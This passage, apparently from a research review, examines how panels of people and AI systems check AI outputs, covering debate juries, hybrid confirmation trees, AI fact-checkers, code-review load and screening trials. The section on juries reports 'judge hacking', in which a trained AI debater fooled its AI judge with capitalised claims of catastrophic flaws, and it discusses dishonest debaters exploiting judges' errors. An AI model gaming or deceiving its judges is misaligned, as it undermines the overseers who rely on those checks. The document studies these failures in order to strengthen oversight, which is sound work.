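In the human discussion rooms, two to four participants chatted by text for 3 to 10 minutes. One of the researchers acted as a neutral coordinator and posted prepared messages encouraging everyone to take part. Participants did not have to agree and gave their final verdicts separately.

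Discussion had almost no effect on accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Only 13 of the 127 people changed their answer, 6 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. But average confidence rose from 66 to 71, so someone who used confidence to decide which verdicts to trust would have trusted these more after the discussion, even though they were no more accurate.

One likely explanation is that the members had little to tell one another, since they had all read the same short debate, none was an expert, and they could not look anything up. Discussion might do more if each member could check a different claim beforehand. The researchers scored the final verdicts person by person, so the study doesn't show how accurate each room's majority would have been after talking.

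In the mixed rooms, two AI judges, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, replaced the other people. The researchers had one AI judge argue for each claim and did not tell the human participants who or what they were talking to. Human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, but the change was not significant. Because the AI judges argued for opposite claims, the participant was in effect reading another short debate rather than hearing two independent opinions.

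The AI judges on these panels became more accurate during the debate, then lost most of that gain in the discussion. Accuracy among those with the true general belief rose from 84% to 99% after the debate and fell to 88% after the discussion. Among those with the false one, it rose from 22% to 33% and fell to 24%. The judges' confidence stayed between 84 and 89 throughout, so it did little to help the human participant tell which one was wrong.

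### Panels made up only of AI judges

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three or seven AI judges, each with an assigned general belief. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a majority vote went from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, but the change was not significant. Panels of seven did not do significantly better than panels of three under any method.

These averages largely reflect the assigned beliefs. After the debate, panels of three were right 95% of the time when most members had been assigned the true belief and 12% when most had been assigned the false one. The researchers used equal numbers of each kind of panel, so the average was almost certain to be near 50%. Without assigned beliefs, a single Claude Sonnet 4 judge was right 85% of the time before the debate and 79% after it.

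Forcing the three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Part of this drop may come from the scoring, which counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and 24 went from a correct majority to a wrong result, so the scoring rule could explain up to two-thirds of those 24 changes.

Discussion without forced agreement helped only diverse panels of seven, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Identical judges tended to give in to the majority whether or not it was right. The diverse panels mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic profile, so the result doesn't show which kind of diversity helped. The researchers did not try voting with diverse panels, and they call all their panel results preliminary.

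### Juries against a judge's weak spots

So far, this section has covered how often a panel judges ordinary debates correctly. But a debater rewarded in training for winning may learn to look for questions that a judge gets wrong, which researchers call judge hacking.

An AI debater has already learned to fool an AI judge. In a post about Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe how one model proposed a solution to a mathematics problem and another attacked it. Training with an opponent closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between a model rewarded for a judge's approval and one rewarded for correct answers. But the attacking model also learned to write in capitals and insist that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The researchers had to limit the length of its messages, because in early experiments without a limit it fooled the judge so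 often that accuracy collapsed.

Human judges could have weaknesses of their own. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) study recursive debates, which split a problem into smaller ones, as Irving's protocol does. This gives a dishonest debater many chances to find a question that the judge will get wrong.

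Suppose a debater can steer the argument to any of 200 questions, and each judge would get 5% of them, or about ten, wrong. To fool a single judge, the debater needs to find only one of those ten. If three judges make their errors independently, their majority is wrong on 0.7% of questions, but there is still a 77% chance that it is wrong on at least one of the 200. With seven such judges, the chance falls to 4%. If all the judges get the same ten questions wrong, a panel of any size is as easy to fool as one person.

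Independent judges therefore help more against a debater that searches for their mistakes than average accuracy suggests. Going from three judges to seven raises accuracy on a random question only from 99.3% to 99.98%, but it makes the debater about twenty times less likely to find a mistake. Real judges share some errors, so the benefit would be smaller than in this example.

Carro and colleagues offer early evidence on several questions that Voudouris, Witte and Akata raise about juries. In the Carro study, identical AI judges kept the majority's false belief however many judges there were, as the argument predicts. Among the human panels, confidence weighting was the most accurate method, though by a margin of only two groups. In the panels that mixed people and AI judges, there was no evidence that adding AI judges helps people more than adding other people does.

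The experiment could not test the main claim, that a diverse jury is harder to exploit. The researchers assigned the debaters' positions and did not tell them what the judges believed, so the debaters could not search for false claims that a particular panel would accept. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average cases rather than the worst ones a debater could find. They also note that their questions required unfamiliar facts but no long chain of reasoning, whereas recursive debate is meant for problems too complex to judge all at once. A direct test would train debaters against a single judge and against a diverse panel, then compare how often each accepts a false claim.

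## AI systems as helpers and as members of the panel

In the mixed panels that judged debates, AI judges talked with people before the final verdict. An AI system can also take part in a check in three simpler ways. It can advise each reviewer, for example by giving a verdict on whether the output is sound. It can cast a vote that counts alongside the reviewers' votes. Or it can settle the outputs on which it has high confidence and pass the rest to people. Any of these can raise overall accuracy, but some make people less likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

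### A person, an AI and a tie-breaker

The hybrid confirmation tree gives the AI a vote. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, who has seen neither answer, breaks the tie. The outcome is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person judges only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

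Suppose each person is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and all three err independently. The tree is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one:

accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 82.6% of the time (0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168). It needs a second person only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happens in 38% of cases, so it needs 1.38 people on average. A majority vote of three people is right 78.4% of the time and needs 2.42 people on average, even if the third votes only when the first two disagree.

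By the rule given earlier for panels of three, two people who are each right 70% of the time can improve on an AI that is right less than 84.5% of the time. If the AI is more accurate than that, adding their votes makes the panel less accurate than the AI alone.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice, where one person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. It used ten existing datasets with about 41,800 human decisions on skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, headlines, online reviews and the risk that an offender would be rearrested. It simulated the tree by pairing people who had judged the same cases without help. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The tree needed a tie-breaker in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset (one passage of the paper gives 22% as the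 lower figure).

The tree therefore used about a third more human judgements than advice did. Berger and colleagues did not compare the tree with two advised people who settle their disagreements, so some of its advantage may come from the extra work.

Across 16 conditions in which the AI explained its judgement, the tree was more accurate in eleven, about equal in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%. According to the formula, adding two such people would lower the AI's accuracy to about 69%.

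### When the AI is wrong

The tree did 10.4 points better than advised people when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it did 11.9 points worse than advised people and 17.2 points worse than people without AI.

This happens because the tree needs two people to overturn the AI but only one to confirm it. If each person has a chance *h* of being right about a case, the tree is right with probability 1 − (1 − *h*)² when the AI is right and *h*² when the AI is wrong. The table continues the earlier example. For the advised person, it uses average rates from the ten datasets, in which people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

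| Procedure | Accuracy when the AI is right | Accuracy when the AI is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One person with AI advice | 80% | 56% | 75% |
| Majority of three people | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 91% | 49% | 83% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The tree has the highest overall accuracy, but it catches fewer of the AI's errors than one person working alone. In the real data, when the first person objected to an AI error, the tie-breaker also rejected it only 47% of the time. Cases that an AI gets wrong seem to mislead many people too.

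The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases across the ten datasets. In every 100 cases, the tree rejected about eight fewer right AI answers than advised people did, and accepted about three more wrong ones. By these figures, advice becomes the better choice once accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

Most of the AI systems in these datasets classified images or text, and the people judged the same cases as the AI rather than checking its work. The case against letting the AI vote is stronger when the panel is reviewing the AI's own answer, because its vote would only repeat that answer and add no information.

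In an earlier example, each reviewer catches 40% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and a quarter of outputs are faulty. If two of these reviewers vote alongside an AI that always approves its own work, both must object for the panel to reject an output. Together they catch only 16% of the faulty outputs and wrongly flag 1% of the sound ones. Accuracy rises slightly, from 77.5% for one reviewer to 78.3%, but the detection rate falls by more than half.

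Asking the same model to check again may not help much, because repeated samples from one model tend to share errors. A different AI system can be a more useful voter, especially if the organiser can adjust how readily it flags outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that the extreme settings reproduce two familiar rules. If the AI approves everything, both people must object for an output to be rejected. If it flags everything, one person's objection is enough, and the two reviewers in the example would catch 64% of faulty outputs and wrongly flag 19% of sound ones.

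### Letting the AI choose what people check

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the third arrangement on real AI outputs. They took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, and had careful human raters establish which were accurate. They then compared online workers with an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The fact-checker judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

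The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, while individual workers were right on 75.1%. A majority vote of the workers, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right on 80.6%. A majority vote of five independent reviewers with the same average accuracy as the workers would have been right on about 90%, so even without AI help, people seem to have made many of the same errors when checking AI work.

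The workers' majority was less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the majority's verdict for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, a significant gain over the AI alone. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

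Under this arrangement, more than half of the AI's mistakes never reached a person. The AI misjudged about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 it was unsure about. Adding more people to the panel would not help with the other 125, because the AI was confident about them and so nobody checked them.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI fact-checker could help people with the 280 sentences it was unsure about. They assigned workers to ten separate groups, one of which got no help while the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. Unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. No other kind of help produced a significant improvement. This included showing workers two AI arguments for opposite verdicts,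 although the fact-checker had no training in arguing both sides and the workers had a lot of text to read.

When the AI's verdict was right, workers who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for unaided workers. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided workers. Seeing only the evidence raised accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided workers).

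A likely reason is that reviewers can simply accept a verdict, but have to decide for themselves what a quotation proves. Suppose an AI system says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the fact-checker finds a page that says construction began in 1932. The fact-checker might wrongly approve the sentence, but a reviewer who reads the quotation can notice the mistake.

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with the evidence on display and took a majority vote. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the majority was right 84.5% of the time, which raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

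A later round makes practice a more plausible explanation. By then, unaided individuals from the same pool of workers were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. The evidence no longer helped individuals significantly, and showing them the AI's full work with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An organiser who tests a helper on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have experience.

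### One helper for the whole panel

An AI helper can make each reviewer more accurate and still make the panel less accurate. Suppose five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, and then all consult the same AI helper, which is right about 80% of outputs. When the helper is right, its advice raises each reviewer's accuracy to 80%, and when it is wrong, its advice lowers their accuracy to 40%. Each reviewer's overall accuracy rises from 70% to 72%.

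The panel's majority does worse, because whenever the helper is wrong, it misleads all five reviewers about the same output.

| Who consults the helper | Majority right when the helper is right | Majority right when the helper is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Two of the five | 88.7% | 65.5% | 84.1% |
| All five | 94.2% | 31.7% | 81.7% |

With nine reviewers, the loss is larger. Their majority is right 90.1% of the time without help, but only 83.8% of the time if they all consult the helper. An organiser who measured only individual accuracy would conclude that the helper was useful and give it to everyone.

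An AI helper shared by all the reviewers can also limit which faults they find. If it highlights suspicious lines in a program and the reviewers read only those lines, they will all miss every fault outside them. If it highlights 60% of the faults, a panel of any size will find at most 60%.

The evidence that this happens in practice is indirect. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers had more similar scores than the ten who did not see them. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports a similar pattern among physicians. On the rarest diseases, their accuracy varied widely without AI, but with the same AI helper they all scored between 46.7% and 50%. Similar scores don't prove that the physicians made the same mistakes.

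In a group, one member could talk the others out of following bad AI advice. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups with individuals when both received AI advice on whether offenders would commit further crimes. The groups made fairer decisions, in that their accuracy differed less between groups of offenders, and they were willing to give the AI more credit when they decided correctly. Neither result shows that groups are better at catching the AI's errors, since decisions can be equally accurate for everyone and still often be wrong.

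In the later paper *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues start from the finding that groups do not always use AI help appropriately. They study what happens when a language model joins the group as a devil's advocate to argue against a proposed decision. This could break up a panel's agreement with a wrong AI. But the devil's advocate will also object to right answers, so it helps only if the members can tell good objections from bad ones.

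### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

The simplest protection is for reviewers to record a verdict before they see the helper's, as the first person in the hybrid confirmation tree does. They also need to do their research first, unlike the freelancers, who did theirs only after seeing GPT-4's answer.

People who judge before seeing the AI's verdict usually keep their own answer when the two disagree, even when the AI is right. Instead of relying on them to change their minds, an organiser can combine the independent verdicts directly or send disagreements to someone who has seen neither verdict.

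A reviewer can answer a short question before comparing their answer with the AI's, but can't check a proof without reading it. They can still read the proof before seeing another AI's opinion of it. If reviewers need help finding the relevant facts, Jain and colleagues' results suggest that it is better to give them sources without a conclusion. In the worked example, letting two of the five reviewers use the helper was slightly better than giving it to nobody and clearly better than giving it to everyone. Giving reviewers different AI helpers might also reduce shared errors if the helpers make different mistakes.

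### Doctors and language models

The strongest evidence for mixing people and AI systems comes from medical diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases for which physicians had given 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed up to five diagnoses for the same cases.

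The researchers translated the diagnoses into standard medical terms and combined the lists with a weighted vote. A first-place diagnosis gets one point, a second-place diagnosis half a point and a third-place diagnosis a third of a point. They then multiplied each score by a weight for the past accuracy of the physician or model that gave the diagnosis. Suppose a physician lists pneumonia and then a blood clot in the lung, while a model lists the clot and then heart failure. If both have a weight of 1, the clot wins with 1.5 points, ahead of pneumonia with 1 and heart failure with 0.5.

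Four of the five models did better than the average physician. Adding one physician's list still improved every model's accuracy, though it helped the best model least. Depending on the model, the correct diagnosis was missing from its list in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases. When both were wrong, a physician and a model were less likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than two models were. This suggests that a person may add more to a panel of AI systems than another AI system would.

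The method works partly because wrong answers can differ from one another. The medical vocabulary contained more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong diagnoses were spread thinly while correct ones accumulated. When people vote only on whether an output is sound, every wrong vote supports the same verdict, so voting is less effective at filtering out errors. The cases came from a training website and may have been harder than ordinary ones, so the gain in a clinic could be smaller.

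### Whether people's votes still add accuracy

Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found that adding a person improved every team of Llama 2 models on a test of predicting neuroscience results when votes were weighted by confidence. Without the weights, adding a person did not reliably help. The researchers deliberately left out the strongest models on the test, because a much better teammate could leave people with nothing to add. The models they used are now old, and the benefit may not last.

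The 2026 evidence may show that this has already begun. When Berger and colleagues tested the hybrid confirmation tree on six datasets, it beat a three-person vote in all of them, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six, even where the AI was only slightly better than the people. As AI systems improve, people must be more accurate for their votes to help. If an AI is right 95% of the time, two independent people must each be right more than 81% of the time for the tree to beat the AI alone.

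People may still help if they vote only where the AI is weak. The workers in Jain and colleagues' study were much less accurate than the AI overall, but their votes on its uncertain cases removed about 13% of its errors, or 29% when they had evidence and, in some cases, more practice. People will add fewer percentage points to overall accuracy if the AI is unsure less often. If it were unsure about only 5% of outputs, and people kept the same 10.8-point advantage on those, they would add about half a point.

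Neither reading settles the question for current models, because papers from 2026 may describe older AI systems. Most of the systems in Berger and colleagues' two papers were older image and text classifiers, and the language model in the headlines data was ChatGPT 3.5, which had an accuracy of 52%. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) compares formal conditions for successful teamwork with seven clinical studies. In one, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips. It appears to be the same colonoscopy study that Berger and colleagues used.

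People's checks can be useful even when they lower overall accuracy. Adding two people who are each right 70% of the time to an AI that is 95% accurate would lower the tree's accuracy to 88.9%. The two would catch 49% of the AI's errors but also reject 9% of its right answers. It is better to leave them out if the AI writes film recommendations, but if it calculates drug doses, it may be worth having someone re-examine the rejected answers, even though most of them would be right.

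## Organising group checks for large volumes of AI work

Checking an AI system's answers takes time, and reviewers may have little to spare. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within twelve months. From January 2024 to April 2026, they followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

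The company reached its target after ten months, by which time AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. Because there were more pull requests and people reviewed a smaller share of them, the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%.

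He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, and the study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a milder pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the most automated work, the rate fell below 30%. The same kind of contributor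 had a rate of only about 50% in early 2024, so AI may not explain all of the difference.

### Adding reviewers only when needed

An organiser can save reviews without losing accuracy by stopping once further votes can't change the verdict. In a panel of three, the third vote matters only if the first two reviewers disagree. Two independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of outputs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the panel averages 2.42 reviews per output instead of three. On 1,000 outputs, that saves 580 reviews.

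The organiser can also leave the size of the panel open and add reviewers until one verdict leads by *k* votes. If sound and faulty outputs are equally common and each reviewer is right with probability *p*, every vote in the lead multiplies the odds on that verdict by *p*/(1 − *p*). The final verdict is therefore right with probability

*A* = *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ),

and takes *k*(2*A* − 1)/(2*p* − 1) reviews on average.

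| Rule, with reviewers who are right 70% of the time | Accuracy | Average reviews per output |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70.0% | 1.00 |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 78.4% | 2.42 |
| Up to five, stopping once three agree | 83.7% | 3.89 |
| Until one verdict leads by two | 84.5% | 3.45 |
| Until one verdict leads by three | 92.7% | 6.41 |

Collecting reviews until one verdict leads by two is more accurate than using a panel of five, and takes fewer reviews on average. It can end after two reviews, while the panel always needs at least three, and the organiser can use the saved reviews for outputs that divide opinion.

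The size of the lead to require depends on the cost of mistakes. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) minimises the chance of a wrong verdict plus the cost of the reviews, and also chooses which person to ask next. If a wrong verdict costs $100 and a review costs $4, the expected cost per output is $34 with one reviewer, $29 with a lead of two and $33 with a lead of three, so the organiser should require a lead of two.

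Outputs that split reviewers almost evenly can use up a lot of reviews. Under the stopping rule in *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014), the expected number of votes grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap in support between the two answers. An output that splits people 55 to 45 therefore needs about four times as many votes as one that splits them 60 to 40. It makes sense to cap the number of votes per output and send any that are still undecided to an expert.

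Stopping rules do not protect against shared errors. If each reviewer has only a 30% chance of judging a misleading output correctly, the first two will agree on the wrong verdict 49% of the time, and the organiser will stop checking.

### One review each, or several on fewer outputs

An organiser with enough reviewers for 1,000 reviews could have one person check each of 1,000 outputs or two people check each of 500. Suppose 10% of outputs are faulty and each reviewer independently finds 60% of the faults. Checking every output once would find 60 faults. Checking half the outputs twice would find only 42, because the second reviewer finds many of the same faults as the first.

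If some outputs are much riskier than others, a second review of a risky output can be a better use of time than a first review of a safe one. Let *q* be the chance that one reviewer finds a fault. The second review of a risky output finds a fault the first missed with probability (1 − *q*)*q* times the fault rate among risky outputs. The first review of a safe output finds a fault with probability *q* times the fault rate among safe outputs. With *q* at 60%, the second review is the better use of time if risky outputs are more than 2.5 times as likely to be faulty as safe ones.

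Spreading reviews thinly is also usually best for measuring an AI system's average quality. Suppose *n* outputs each get *k* ratings, the outputs' true quality has variance *σ*²ₒ, and the reviewers' random error has variance *σ*²ᵣ. The variance of the overall average is (*σ*²ₒ + *σ*²ᵣ/*k*)/*n*. With a fixed budget of *B* ratings, *n* is *B*/*k*, so the variance becomes

(*kσ*²ₒ + *σ*²ᵣ)/*B*,

which is smallest when *k* is 1. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same when researchers rank systems by human ratings. One rating on each of *n* documents gave consistently more stable rankings than two ratings on each of half as many.

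The best choice between more ratings per item and more items can differ when each output needs its own reliable score. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations to compare two models by how closely they matched human judgements. When the measure was the average distance from those judgements, more ratings per item worked better, and even with 1,000 items, each needed at least 25 raters. When the measure counted which model won on each item, more items worked better.

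Reviewers can be consistently strict or lenient, and rating more outputs doesn't average that out if the same few people do all the rating. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took raters' habits into account, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another.

### When faults are rare

Suppose one output in 100 is faulty, and each reviewer flags 80% of faulty outputs and 5% of sound ones. Among 10,000 outputs, one reviewer would flag 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 14% of the flagged outputs would be faulty. If a quarter of all outputs were faulty, that figure would be 84%.

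| Rule for rejecting an output | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer flags it | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two reviewers both flag it | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| At least one of two flags it | 96 | 965 | 9% |

Requiring two independent flags makes rejections much more reliable but misses 36 of the 100 faults. Rejecting an output when either checker flags it misses only 4 faults but also rejects almost a tenth of sound outputs.

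The two rules also require different numbers of reviews. If an output needs two flags, the second reviewer has to read only the 575 outputs that the first one flagged, which makes 10,575 reviews in total. If one flag is enough, the second reviewer has to read the 9,425 outputs that the first one passed, which makes 19,425.

Having a second reviewer confirm flags works less well if the same things mislead both reviewers. If the second reviewer confirmed 30% of the first one's false alarms instead of 5%, about 149 sound outputs would be flagged twice, and only 30% of rejections would be right.

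### Missed faults and planted ones

These figures assume that reviewers stay equally alert however rarely they find anything, but experiments in which people search pictures for a target suggest otherwise. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention.

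Adding a second person may not help find rare targets, as the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues had two people search together, which did not raise detection of rare targets. A later study by Kunar and colleagues did find a benefit from double reading, where two people read the same case.

Planting known targets among the real ones has worked better. Airports do this with software that adds a fake gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried a similar method with students searching for rare letters among similar shapes. In an experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no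 significant rise in false alarms.

The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that the researchers planted. In another of their experiments, students looked for both T and O, but the planted targets were all one letter, and detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, rather than searching more of the picture. An organiser who plants only arithmetic mistakes in AI-written reports may therefore make reviewers better at finding those mistakes without helping them find invented sources.

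An experiment on AI-written code also found lapses, although reading code is different from searching pictures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work through programming tasks with an AI agent. On some tasks, the code contained a fault that the automated tests did not catch, and participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. These lapses occurred even though faults were common, with two-thirds of the tasks containing one of some kind.

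A visible failure may have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task on which the tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Six people did those 11 tasks, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

An organiser can also plant faults to measure detection, as with the test items described earlier. Adding 42 faulty outputs to 1,000 outputs that contain 10 real faults raises the share of faulty outputs from 1% to 5%, for about 4% more reviewing. The organiser must then make sure that no planted faults are released.

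### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening has long relied on two people checking the same case. Like checking AI outputs in bulk, it involves large volumes, rare faults and too few experts. In Britain, two readers examine each woman's X-rays and decide whether to recall her for more tests. If they disagree, other readers settle the case, which is called arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall.

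Even two readers miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that the German programme, which also uses double reading, detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a different arrangement. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The AI scored each case from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read cases scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also helped the radiologists with detection.

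| MASAI result | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Detection rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Women recalled (interim result) | 2.0% | 2.2% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the number of readings fell by 44.2%. The recall figures come from an interim analysis of 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which show a significantly higher detection rate. The fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out an increase of 20% or more. Because the AI both determined how many people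 read each case and helped them read it, the trial cannot show how much each change contributed.

Other studies have replaced one of the two readers with AI, much like the hybrid confirmation tree. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, so the pair met the researchers' standard for being no worse.

Replacing the second reader with AI moves some of the work to arbitration. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past cases of 45,602 British women, with 22 readers arbitrating. The replacement halved ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53% overall, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements. If an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, the published counts imply that total reading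 time fell by about a third, although the paper gives 40%.

Arbitration removed most false alarms, but also some of the AI's useful flags. The reader or the AI had flagged 11.8% of women without cancer before arbitration, and only 3.2% remained flagged afterwards, which spared about 3,900 women a recall. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women whose cancers doctors found at that screening, in the following years or at the next screening. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancers had a known location, so the arbitrators were not always ignoring good evidence.

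After arbitration, detection was about the same with AI as with two human readers (49.2% and 48.0%). These rates look low because they include cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which may not have been visible at the time. The AI had flagged many of those cancers early, but most of the benefit was lost because the people making the final decision rejected its flags.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a more cautious arrangement, used in the British GEMINI study. Two readers decided whether to recall each woman, and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers reviewed her case. The AI could therefore add recalls but not remove any. This keeps the readers' judgements independent but doesn't reduce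 their reading time.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require double checking for one kind of AI output. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a fingerprint lock.

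The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This could exempt many of the uses in which a false match does the most harm.

The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for this category of systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

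The rule works like requiring two flags, except that both people must confirm the output before anyone acts on it. Suppose a system reports 100 matches, 60 of them right, and each reviewer confirms 90% of right matches and 20% of wrong ones. One reviewer would confirm 54 right matches and 8 wrong ones. If two independent reviewers had to confirm each match, about 49 right matches and fewer than 2 wrong ones would pass.

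However, a face-matching system selects people who look alike, so its mistakes are likely to fool both reviewers. If the same lookalikes fooled both, all 8 wrong matches would pass. The article requires separate verification but does not specify whether the second person may see the first person's verdict. Seeing it would make their errors still more similar.

### A workflow for 10,000 outputs

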